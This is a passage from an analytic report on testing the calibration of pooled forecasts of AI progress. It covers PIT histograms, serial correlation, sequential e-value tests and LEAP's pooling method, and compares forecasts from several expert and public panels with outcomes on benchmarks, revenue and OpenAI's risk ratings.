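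Suppose progress in one year is one standard deviation faster than expected (G = 1) and ρ = 0.5. About 84% of outcomes then exceed their forecast medians. About 52% fall in the top quarter of their forecast distributions and only 3% in the bottom quarter, and the mean PIT is 0.72. Progress is at least this much faster than expected in about one year in six, and at least this much slower equally often.

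The histogram for that year slopes steeply upwards, as it would for forecasters who always underestimate progress. Adding more questions from the same year makes the slope clearer but doesn't strengthen the evidence for a lasting bias. The PITs within a year are also close together, with an average variance around their own mean of 0.043, compared with 0.083 for a uniform distribution. Someone who concluded that the forecasts were always too low and too wide would shift them up and narrow them, and would do badly if progress was slow the next year.

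Marzban and colleagues give an example from weather forecasting, where a warm spell can affect many consecutive days. They simulated a series of 1,000 reliable forecasts and outcomes in which each value was correlated at 0.7 with the one before. One series had a rank histogram with a pronounced slope, but 20 repetitions together were consistent with a flat one. For real data, they recommend a *block bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole seasons at random from the record, with replacement, and recalculates the histogram each time. The spread of the results shows how uneven the histogram might be by chance.

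For AI, the natural block would be a year or the period between major model releases. But three years of outcomes give only ten different sets of years to draw, too few to measure the spread. An analyst can still check whether the histograms for separate years slope in the same direction, since a lasting bias should appear in most of them.

### Repeated questions and overlapping forecasts

Panels often answer the same question several times, or a similar one each month. This increases the number of PITs, but the forecasts cover largely overlapping periods.

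*Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) shows which outcome ranks are independent when the forecasts are reliable. A reliable forecast already uses every outcome known when it is issued, so the new outcome's rank among the ensemble members must be independent of the ranks known by then. If forecasts look ten steps ahead, ranks ten or more steps apart are independent, but closer ones generally are not.

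Bröcker simulated 100 seven-member ensemble forecasts that were reliable by construction, each looking ten steps ahead. The ordinary chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.0019, which appeared to be strong evidence against reliability. Bröcker's corrected test, which estimates the correlations between nearby ranks from the data, gave 0.72. That correction requires a long record from a process whose statistical behaviour stays the same, and no AI panel has such a record.

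A rough calculation gives the effective sample size for a panel. Suppose news about a benchmark arrives in equal and independent monthly amounts, and the panel makes a forecast at the start of each month for a year. If all 12 forecasts are for the score at the end of December, the errors of the January and February forecasts have a correlation of 0.96, and those of the January and July forecasts 0.71. For estimating the average error, the 12 forecasts are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If each forecast instead looks exactly 12 months ahead, so that there are 12 different outcomes, they are equivalent to about 1.5.

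The overlap is even greater when several yes-or-no questions ask whether the same score will pass 50%, 60% and 70%, because one number resolves them all. Questions about the best score so far at different dates also constrain each other, since that score can't fall.

### Tests that stay valid as outcomes arrive

Outcomes arrive one at a time, and people look at the record whenever an interesting one comes in. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the analyst fixed the sample size in advance. An analyst who recalculates the p-value after every outcome and stops when it falls below 5% has a well over 5% chance of a false alarm.

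Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) test calibration with *e-values* in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It is like the payoff from betting one dollar against calibration at fair odds, and multiplying successive e-values is like reinvesting the winnings. If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An analyst can therefore check the product as often as they like and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20.

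A bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the outcome is above the forecast median and by 0.5 if it is below. Seven successive outcomes above the median turn one dollar into 1.5⁷, or 17.1 dollars, just short of 20. An eighth brings the total to 25.6 dollars. One outcome above the median and one below turn one dollar into 0.75 dollars.

Any probability density on [0, 1], evaluated at the PIT, is also a valid e-value. Arnold and colleagues fit a beta density to the earlier PITs and use it to bet on the next one, so the bet adapts to the faults seen so far. They place no bets on the first ten outcomes, which would be half of a panel's first 20. With 360 simulated outcomes, this method detected dispersion errors more often than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, but bias less often.

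Following the product over time can also reveal faults that a histogram of the whole record hides. For wind forecasts at Schwerin in Germany, the PIT histogram looked nearly flat and the final product was close to zero, but the product had exceeded ten million at the end of 2011. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards. Changes in the product show which periods to examine more closely, but, as *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) points out, an e-value does not show which kind of fault is present.

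Correlation is still a problem with e-values, because multiplying them is valid only if each bet is fair given the results of the earlier ones. If seven questions resolve in the same year, one can average their e-values and multiply the averages across years, because an average of e-values is still an e-value. With the simple bet above, a year with seven outcomes above the median turns $1 into $1.50, rather than the $17.09 from multiplying all seven, and reaching $20 takes eight such years in a row.

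Forecasts with overlapping periods need a similar adjustment. For monthly forecasts that look a year ahead, Arnold and colleagues' method splits the record into 12 sequences, one for each calendar month, multiplies the e-values within each sequence and averages the 12 products. To allow stopping at any time with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average of the sequences' highest products so far must reach about 135 instead of 20.

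They also provide a test for forecasts that consist only of percentiles, which suits a site that publishes quartiles. The test calculates the lowest and highest PIT that the published percentiles allow for each outcome, and finds evidence against calibration only if even the lowest values are too high or even the highest are too low.

### Events that happen only once

None of these methods can test forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, because no such forecast has resolved. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's main weaknesses. It defines AGI roughly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

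Even after AGI arrives, a thousand forecasts of its date can be tested against only one outcome, and people may disagree about when it happened. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The same arrival year could therefore be later than the median forecast under one definition and earlier under the other.

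Until the event happens, we know only a lower limit for its PIT. If a forecast gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by today and it has not arrived, the PIT is above 0.2, which hardly tests the forecast.

Questions about the dates of smaller milestones resolve sooner, but looking only at the milestones that have happened can mislead. Suppose a calibrated panel gave each of ten milestones a 40% chance of happening by now. On average, four will have happened, all with PITs below 0.4. A histogram of those four alone would suggest that progress was much faster than the panel expected. The analyst should either count the other six as PITs somewhere above 0.4, or divide the four known PITs by 0.4, which makes them uniform on 0 to 1 if the panel was calibrated.

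Revisions to forecasts provide another partial check. Calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will revise a forecast, because they would already have revised it. The survey's median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in the survey a year before. One such jump may be a reasonable response to news. If the same people raised their probability of AGI by a fixed date year after year, that would suggest they were slow to respond to evidence, although several years of unexpectedly fast progress could produce the same pattern.

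The remaining option is to judge forecasters of AGI by their record on other questions. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that this approach would help much for elections, since a model that does well on sports or congressional races may fail on presidential ones. Their doubt applies at least as strongly to AGI. A forecast of next year's benchmark score depends mostly on recent trends, while a forecast of AGI also depends on whether those trends will continue for years and whether high scores will translate into useful work. Professional economic forecasters were underconfident when forecasting up to a year ahead and overconfident when forecasting further ahead, so even the direction of a panel's error on short-term questions may not carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would provide more relevant outcomes if some milestones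 were several years away.

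## How panels on AI progress combine their forecasts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI milestones roughly once a month. LEAP is unusual in publishing linear pools of its experts' answers and showing how much of each pool's variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty and how much from their disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the first three surveys, or waves. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

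### From three percentiles to a pool

For most numerical questions, LEAP produces a pooled distribution as follows:

1. Each panelist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The prizes for accuracy depend on a score that rewards honest percentiles. For the 25th percentile, for example, it penalises an overestimate three times as heavily as an equally large underestimate.
2. The researchers move impossible values to the nearest possible one and drop answers whose percentiles are out of order. These checks affect less than 1% of forecasts.
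3. They fit a curve to each panelist's percentiles by least squares. It is a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one limit, as an amount of money does.
4. They take the weighted average of these curves, which is a linear pool.
5. They split the pool's variance into a within-forecaster and a between-forecaster part.

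The weights correct for who chose to respond, not for accuracy. For example, 18% of invitees worked at a top AI lab but only 8% of respondents did, and weighting raises their share to 16%. Each of the four professions also receives a quarter of the total weight. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to the results. They also note that the pool may not be the most accurate combination, and cite the finding that linear pools of calibrated forecasts are miscalibrated.

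Their main warning is that the tails, which make up half of each person's distribution, come from the fitted curve, because nobody states anything below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. On the question about global private investment in AI in 2030, the median expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. A gamma distribution fitted to these numbers has a standard deviation of about $180 billion. A lognormal distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, fits them at least as well but has a standard deviation of about $215 billion, so its variance is some 40% higher. If the same were true of every panelist, switching from gamma to lognormal with the same answers would change an even split between uncertainty and disagreement to roughly 57% uncertainty and 43% disagreement.

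### Three ranges for one question

LEAP asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2030. The median expert forecast was 18%, and Murphy and colleagues report three ranges around it.

| Range | Values | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% | Disagreement |
| Median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% to 28% | Individual uncertainty |
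| 25th and 75th percentiles of the linear pool | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both |

The number 9% appears twice with different meanings. A quarter of the experts had a median forecast of 9% or less, and the median expert gave a 25% chance to an outcome of 9% or less. The two ranges are similar only because the experts' disagreement is about as large as their uncertainty. If every expert had given quartiles of 9%, 18% and 28%, the range of the medians would have been zero, and the pool's quartiles would have been about 9% and 28%. If every expert had been certain of their own median, the median expert's range would have been zero, and the pool's quartiles would have been 9% and 30%.

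The researchers calculate the "median expert" forecast by taking the median of all the 25th percentiles, then of all the 50th, and then of all the 75th, so the three numbers may come from three different people. Murphy and colleagues therefore caution against reading 9% to 28% as an ordinary confidence interval. This calculation is a form of quantile averaging that uses medians, so LEAP provides two pooled forecasts for the same question. The middle half of the linear pool is 27 percentage points wide, compared with 19 for the quantile average.

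Other questions show how the three ranges separate when disagreement is larger or smaller.

| Question and group | Middle half of medians | Median quartiles | Linear pool's quartiles | Variance within forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, experts | 10% to 40% | 8% to 35% | 6.9% to 46.2% | 53% |
| The same, public | 5% to 29% | 5% to 20% | 4% to 31% | 34% |
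| AI-discovered share of new drug sales in 2040, experts | 10% to 50% | 10% to 43% | 8.4% to 53.8% | 48% |

The public's median quartiles imply a one-in-four chance that the share of driverless trips will exceed 20%, whereas the linear pool implies the same chance that it will exceed 31%.

### Shares of experts and probabilities

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Murphy and colleagues, 23% of experts expect AI to score at least 90% on the benchmark's first three tiers by the end of 2030. This figure is the share of experts whose median forecast is that high, not a pooled probability.

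Suppose that 23 of 100 experts give a median forecast of 90% or more. Each of them then gives saturation, a score of 90% or more, a chance of at least 50%, and each of the other 77 gives it a chance of at most 50%. The average of their probabilities could be anywhere from 11.5% to 61.5%. The other published answers narrow this range only slightly. The median 75th percentile was 93%, so at least half of the experts gave a chance of 25% or more to a score of 93% or above, which raises the lower limit to about 18%. Calculating the actual pooled probability, which is the area of the linear pool above 90%, requires the individual forecasts.

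Another 23% in the paper is easy to misread. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best description at the end of 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. An expert could give this answer because they were sure that 23% of panelists would choose it, or because they saw a 23% chance that all of them would. Only in the second case does the expert think the rapid scenario might win a majority. After readers pointed out this ambiguity, the Institute revised both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

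### What the panelists share

LEAP's panelists start with much of the same evidence, because each question comes with background text, links and usually a recent baseline figure. Some questions also include a chart of past values, on which panelists can drag their forecasts. The question on electricity gave AI's share of US consumption in 2024 as 1.0%. It also listed two projections for all data centres and an Epoch AI estimate that AI could reach about 10% by 2030. The median expert forecast 7% for 2030. It is unknown how much the listed numbers influenced this forecast, because no comparison group saw different ones.

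A mistake in such material reaches every panelist. For the question about work hours, panelists saw a baseline of 2% from an early version of a survey study. The range in a later version has a midpoint of 4.1%. Experts who multiplied the baseline by an expected growth factor would all have started from a number about half as large as the revised one. Their disagreement would not reveal that the baseline was low, just as disagreement did not reveal the shared misreading in the earlier model with three forecasters.

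Panelists also use public evidence selectively. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Experts who gave high probabilities most often cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Those who gave low probabilities mostly did not mention it, a pattern that fits the partial information framework.

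Private information is probably scarcer. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, but Murphy and colleagues say that several panelists skip questions on which they have insider information. Skipping these questions is sensible in a survey with prizes, but it removes some of the evidence that would add most to a pool.

### What the variance split can and cannot show

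Across all questions that asked for percentiles, each forecaster's own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance of the experts' pools, and disagreement between forecasters made up 51%. For the public, the figures were 37% and 63%. The split can change with the horizon. For work hours, the standard deviation of the experts' pool rose from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the share of variance from forecasters' own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. In standard deviations, that uncertainty grew by a factor of about 3.5 and disagreement by a factor of about 4.5.

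A large between-forecaster share does not mean that the experts know different things. In the model with three forecasters, the within-forecaster share was 82% both when each forecaster had a private signal and when all three read the same evidence with independent errors and had no private information.

Disagreement also depends on who is on the panel, how they read the questions and how the survey is run. LEAP asked its invitees to nominate two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to 172 further invitations and may have affected how varied the panel is. The researchers dropped a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, and milder differences in interpretation could easily go unnoticed. Sarma and colleagues describe a review of 13 studies of AI that used the Delphi method, in which experts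 answer anonymously, receive feedback and answer again. If their answers converge between rounds, the between-forecaster share falls, even if the forecasts have not become more accurate.

The split does not measure calibration either, since its calculation uses no outcomes. Because it is a ratio, it would also stay the same if every expert's range and all the distances between experts doubled, even though this would make the pool twice as wide.

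But it does allow the earlier check, which needs no outcomes. Forecasters are overconfident if disagreement makes up more than half of their pools' variance on average. The public's share is 63%, well above half, so the public's ranges are very probably too narrow. The experts' share is 51%, which is too close to half for a firm conclusion because the variances depend heavily on the fitted tails. Still, the experts' ranges could be wide enough only if the pooled mean turned out to be almost exactly right on nearly every question, which is unlikely.

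Even so, the experts' linear pools may have about the right width. For that to be true with a split of 49% to 51%, typical errors must be about 1.75 times the experts' stated standard deviations. That ratio is within the range for professional forecasts of growth and inflation one to two years ahead.

Using the continuous ranked probability score instead of the variance would make the split less sensitive to the tails. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* provides the theory.

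### Averaging curves over time

Questions about when something will happen need a distribution over dates. The research project AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers such questions since 2016, and its papers include *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents give a few points on a curve of probability over time, such as the year by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. The analysts fit a curve to each person's points and average the curves year by year. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of conference attendees, similarly fitted gamma distributions by least squares before combining them.

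Averaging probabilities year by year produces a linear pool of arrival dates. Its 50% date need not equal the median of the individual 50% dates. Suppose three researchers have 50% dates that are 10, 20 and 100 years away, and each gives the event a constant yearly chance of happening if it has not happened already. (This gives an exponential curve, a special case of the gamma.) The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 23 years. It also gives a 10% chance that the event takes more than 175 years, almost entirely because of the third researcher. Quantile averaging with the median would instead give a 10% chance that it takes more than 66 years.

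*Forecasting Transformative AI* also draws 95% confidence intervals around some of its averaged curves. Such an interval normally shows how much the average might change with a different sample of respondents. It gets narrower as more people answer, even if all of them are very uncertain about the date.

The latest AI Impacts survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 2098. The 56-year gap between the answers to the two questions is partly due to differences in definitions and in how the questions were asked, but the researchers could not fully explain it. A pooled curve for either question reflects the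 respondents' uncertainty and disagreement, but not the possibility that different wording would have moved the whole curve by decades.

The sample may matter too. The survey invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at such venues.

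### Splitting disagreement by cause

A variance decomposition can also separate the sources of disagreement among forecasters. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would progress.

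Forecasters can disagree about the pace of AI progress or about its effects on economic growth. In one example, two economists both give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect annual growth of 2% without it. If progress is rapid, one expects growth of 3% and the other expects 7%, so their overall forecasts are 2.25% and 3.25%. They disagree only about the effects of AI. If they had instead agreed on 5% growth under rapid progress but given it chances of 15% and 35%, their forecasts would have been 2.45% and 3.05%, and they would have disagreed only about the pace of progress.

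This economic split and LEAP's measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. LEAP's split compares disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty, which the economic split leaves out. The economic split is more useful for predicting how a pool will respond to news. If experts disagree mostly about AI's economic effects, a year of fast progress on benchmarks may leave their growth forecasts nearly as far apart as before. But the economic split does not show whether they disagree because of private evidence, different economic models or errors.

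The study's chart of growth forecasts needs the same careful reading as LEAP's ranges. According to the chart's note, which Klement reproduces in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the shaded bands run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile. The bands are therefore quantile averages, not percentiles of a linear pool.

### Later waves

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It presents medians, means and median quartiles and mentions no change to the pooling method, but such summaries can leave out a good deal. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the Institute's post about the fifth wave lacked important nuance from the full report.

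The main new feature of LEAP's eighth wave was a question repeated from the first, which asked panelists to estimate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages compare the same people, so the increases can't be due to a change in who answered. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so changes in its forecast dates may partly reflect who responded. LEAP will never resolve the impact question, because the researchers consider it inherently subjective, so the answers can show how opinions change but not whether they are calibrated.

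Panelists in the same wave did not always have the same information. For one question, they forecast how long a software task, measured by the time human experts need, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Some of the disagreement on this question could therefore reflect when people answered.

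The wave also asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050 with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Someone who held all the median views would therefore give it only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until some years later.

This question depends on the panel's future opinion, so it could resolve without any independent measurement of what AI can do. The question about work hours may have a similar problem. If no suitable study exists on the resolution date, the Institute will ask the panelists for their best estimate of the current figure and use that as the outcome. A probability integral transform calculated from that outcome would partly compare the panel's forecasts with its own later estimates, and a misunderstanding the panelists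 still shared could go undetected.

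## How AI outcomes fell against the pooled forecasts

Three groups of pooled forecasts about AI now have outcomes: a tournament from 2022, a survey about 2025, and the early waves of LEAP. The organisers seldom published full distributions, so for most questions we know only whether the outcome was above or below the median, or which quartiles it fell between.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest held from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

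| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

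All four results fell on the fast side of both groups' forecasts. How surprising this is depends on how correlated the results were. If they were independent, Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, gives 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts. The experts' record would be unremarkable even in this case, which is the least favourable to them. Twice the average of the individual p-values is a valid combined p-value whatever the correlations, and it is 19% for the superforecasters and 49% for the experts. The evidence against the superforecasters could therefore be strong or very weak.

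The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So any tendency to expect slow progress was specific to AI, or the forecasters expected too little variation between technologies.

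Across all 38 questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the pooled forecasts did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of past trends, and individuals did no better than an algorithm that assumed no change. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such algorithms.

### Seven numbers for the end of 2025

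Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than most experts. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group.

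| Question | Value shown or known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
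| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast and two were below it. If the questions were independent and the medians correct, five or more would be above the median 23% of the time. Two of the five, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were above it by less than 3% of the forecast, so a slightly different evaluation could have put them below it. The RE-Bench outcome came from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and untested models might have scored higher.

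The last column is better evidence about interval width than the medians are. Giving an interval was optional, and between 35% and 40% of those who answered each question gave a usable one. About 77% of these 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the stated 80%. For comparison, the typical COVID-19 scenario model's 95% intervals contained only about 40% of outcomes. People who volunteer an interval may be better at setting one, and 906 intervals around seven outcomes provide at most seven independent tests. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the coverage figure for that question may still use the old score. Even so, there is little sign that these respondents were generally overconfident. If individual forecasters' distributions were about the right width and the forecasters disagreed, a linear pool of those distributions would have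 been too wide.

Revenue was the worst miss, partly because of an outdated baseline. Respondents saw a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. At the end of that year, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline shown, and the same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion. That closes two fifths of the gap between the median forecast and the actual revenue of $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap was a real surprise, because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year and many respondents had extrapolated twofold or threefold growth.

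The other misses had reasons specific to each benchmark. Some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they might suggest that the companies' models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88%, slightly above the share of problems (87%) that at least one model tested by Epoch AI could solve.

Forecasts of the top FrontierMath score shifted during the survey. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. The pooled median was almost exactly right, but only because it combined people who lacked the news with people who overreacted to it, so we shouldn't expect the same accuracy again.

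### Risk levels at OpenAI

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models under its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical.

| Change by the end of 2025 | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
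| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

All three changes that could be resolved happened. If they were independent, the median probabilities would imply about a 12% chance of this. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Almost two thirds of the total comes from the third question, where many respondents doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons.

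Extremizing the pooled forecasts by squaring their odds would have worsened the average Brier score to 0.29. It would have raised the first two probabilities to 69% and 78% but lowered the third to 16%. Three outcomes are too few to establish a rule, but they show that an exponent above 1 worsens the score when the pool is on the wrong side of 50%.

### LEAP's forecasts of mathematics scores

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's experts gave quartile forecasts for FrontierMath scores at three later dates. The best score at the time was 19%, according to the survey's baseline. Murphy and colleagues report the median of each quartile across experts, so the ranges below are quantile averages, not linear pools.

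| Date | Experts' quartiles | Public's quartiles | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23%, 31%, 41% | 20%, 27%, 35% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 38%, 55%, 70% | 28%, 38%, 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 52%, 75%, 93% | 36%, 50%, 65% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 outcome was just below the experts' upper quartile (41.3% before rounding) and above the public's. It was also higher than three quarters of the experts' individual medians (the middle half ran from 27.3% to 37.5%). The outcome therefore falls in the top quarter of the medians, but only in the third quarter of the distribution based on the experts' own stated uncertainty. A linear pool would add the disagreement between experts to that uncertainty, which would place the outcome slightly nearer the centre. If the distributions were normal, this would widen the forecast by about 15%.

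The 94% comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares several groups' forecasts with results up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025, so he was scoring his own forecasts as well as his colleagues'. He also chose which questions to discuss. He dates his FrontierMath forecast of 32% to the end of 2026, but LEAP did not ask about that date, so he probably means the end of 2025.

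Since the question asks for the best score so far, 94% would already put the 2027 outcome far above the experts' upper quartile. The 2030 question is less certain because its resolution rules cover only the first three tiers of FrontierMath, in the version that existed in April 2025. If the problems change, LEAP plans to have someone test models on the original version. According to systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark underwent extensive corrections in 2026, and an earlier review of 35 problems had found two with wrong reference answers.

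If that error rate were typical, a model that solved every problem would score only about 94% on the original version. A model that scored 94% on a corrected version might get about 89% on the original, which is below the experts' upper quartile of 93%. So it matters which version produced the 94%, and better models may not settle the question if the original answer key contains errors.

The speed of the change in 2026 was hard to foresee even a few months ahead. In October 2025, an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Other forecasters had been too optimistic about 2025. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* shows a pooled estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters. In early 2025, a small prediction market with the same title gave a 59% chance to scores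 above 50%. The outcome fell between about the 15th and 27th percentiles of the market's distribution.

The same score was above LEAP's forecast, almost equal to the AI Digest survey's, and below the market's. LEAP's forecasters expected a lower score than the market's traders did, even though they answered later and had less time left to predict. One possible reason is that LEAP showed them a baseline of 19%, measured by Epoch AI, while the 24% in the AI Digest survey came from OpenAI's internal testing.

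### LEAP's other forecasts

LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute said the question would resolve at 33% or higher, and that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

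That post is the closest the Institute has come to an accuracy report for LEAP, but a reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight out of 15. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. Because the question counts the highest score of any model, luck can raise the outcome but not lower it. Forecasters should have allowed for this, but part of the surprise may be noise in the test.

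The Forecasting Research Institute gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public on the eighth wave's question about the length of software tasks at the end of 2026. METR's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes was already above the public's median but below the other two. Todd had predicted six hours, which would exceed all three medians, and thought in October that this was on track.

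The experts' quartiles for the share of work hours assisted by generative AI at the end of 2025 were 2.5%, 4% and 6%. Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%, which is above their median but within their middle half. The panelists saw an outdated baseline of 2%, so their median forecast implied that use would double. If the outcome belongs to the revised series, which started at 4.1%, use grew by about 40%. In that case, the experts overestimated growth even though their median forecast for the level was too low.

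Revenue again rose faster than forecast. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

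Todd scores five of his own forecasts. Three outcomes were within his intervals, and the other two, test scores and company revenue, were much higher than he expected. He and most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by this point.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, although formal validation could take several years. A year earlier, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had collected forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast among 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter 10% or less. Todd's own probability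 was 7% by the end of 2027.

Other groups expected a longer wait. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd. On Metaculus's question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of resolution before 2030. The question does not distinguish between dates before 2030, so if it resolves by then, we will know only that the PIT was below 0.265.

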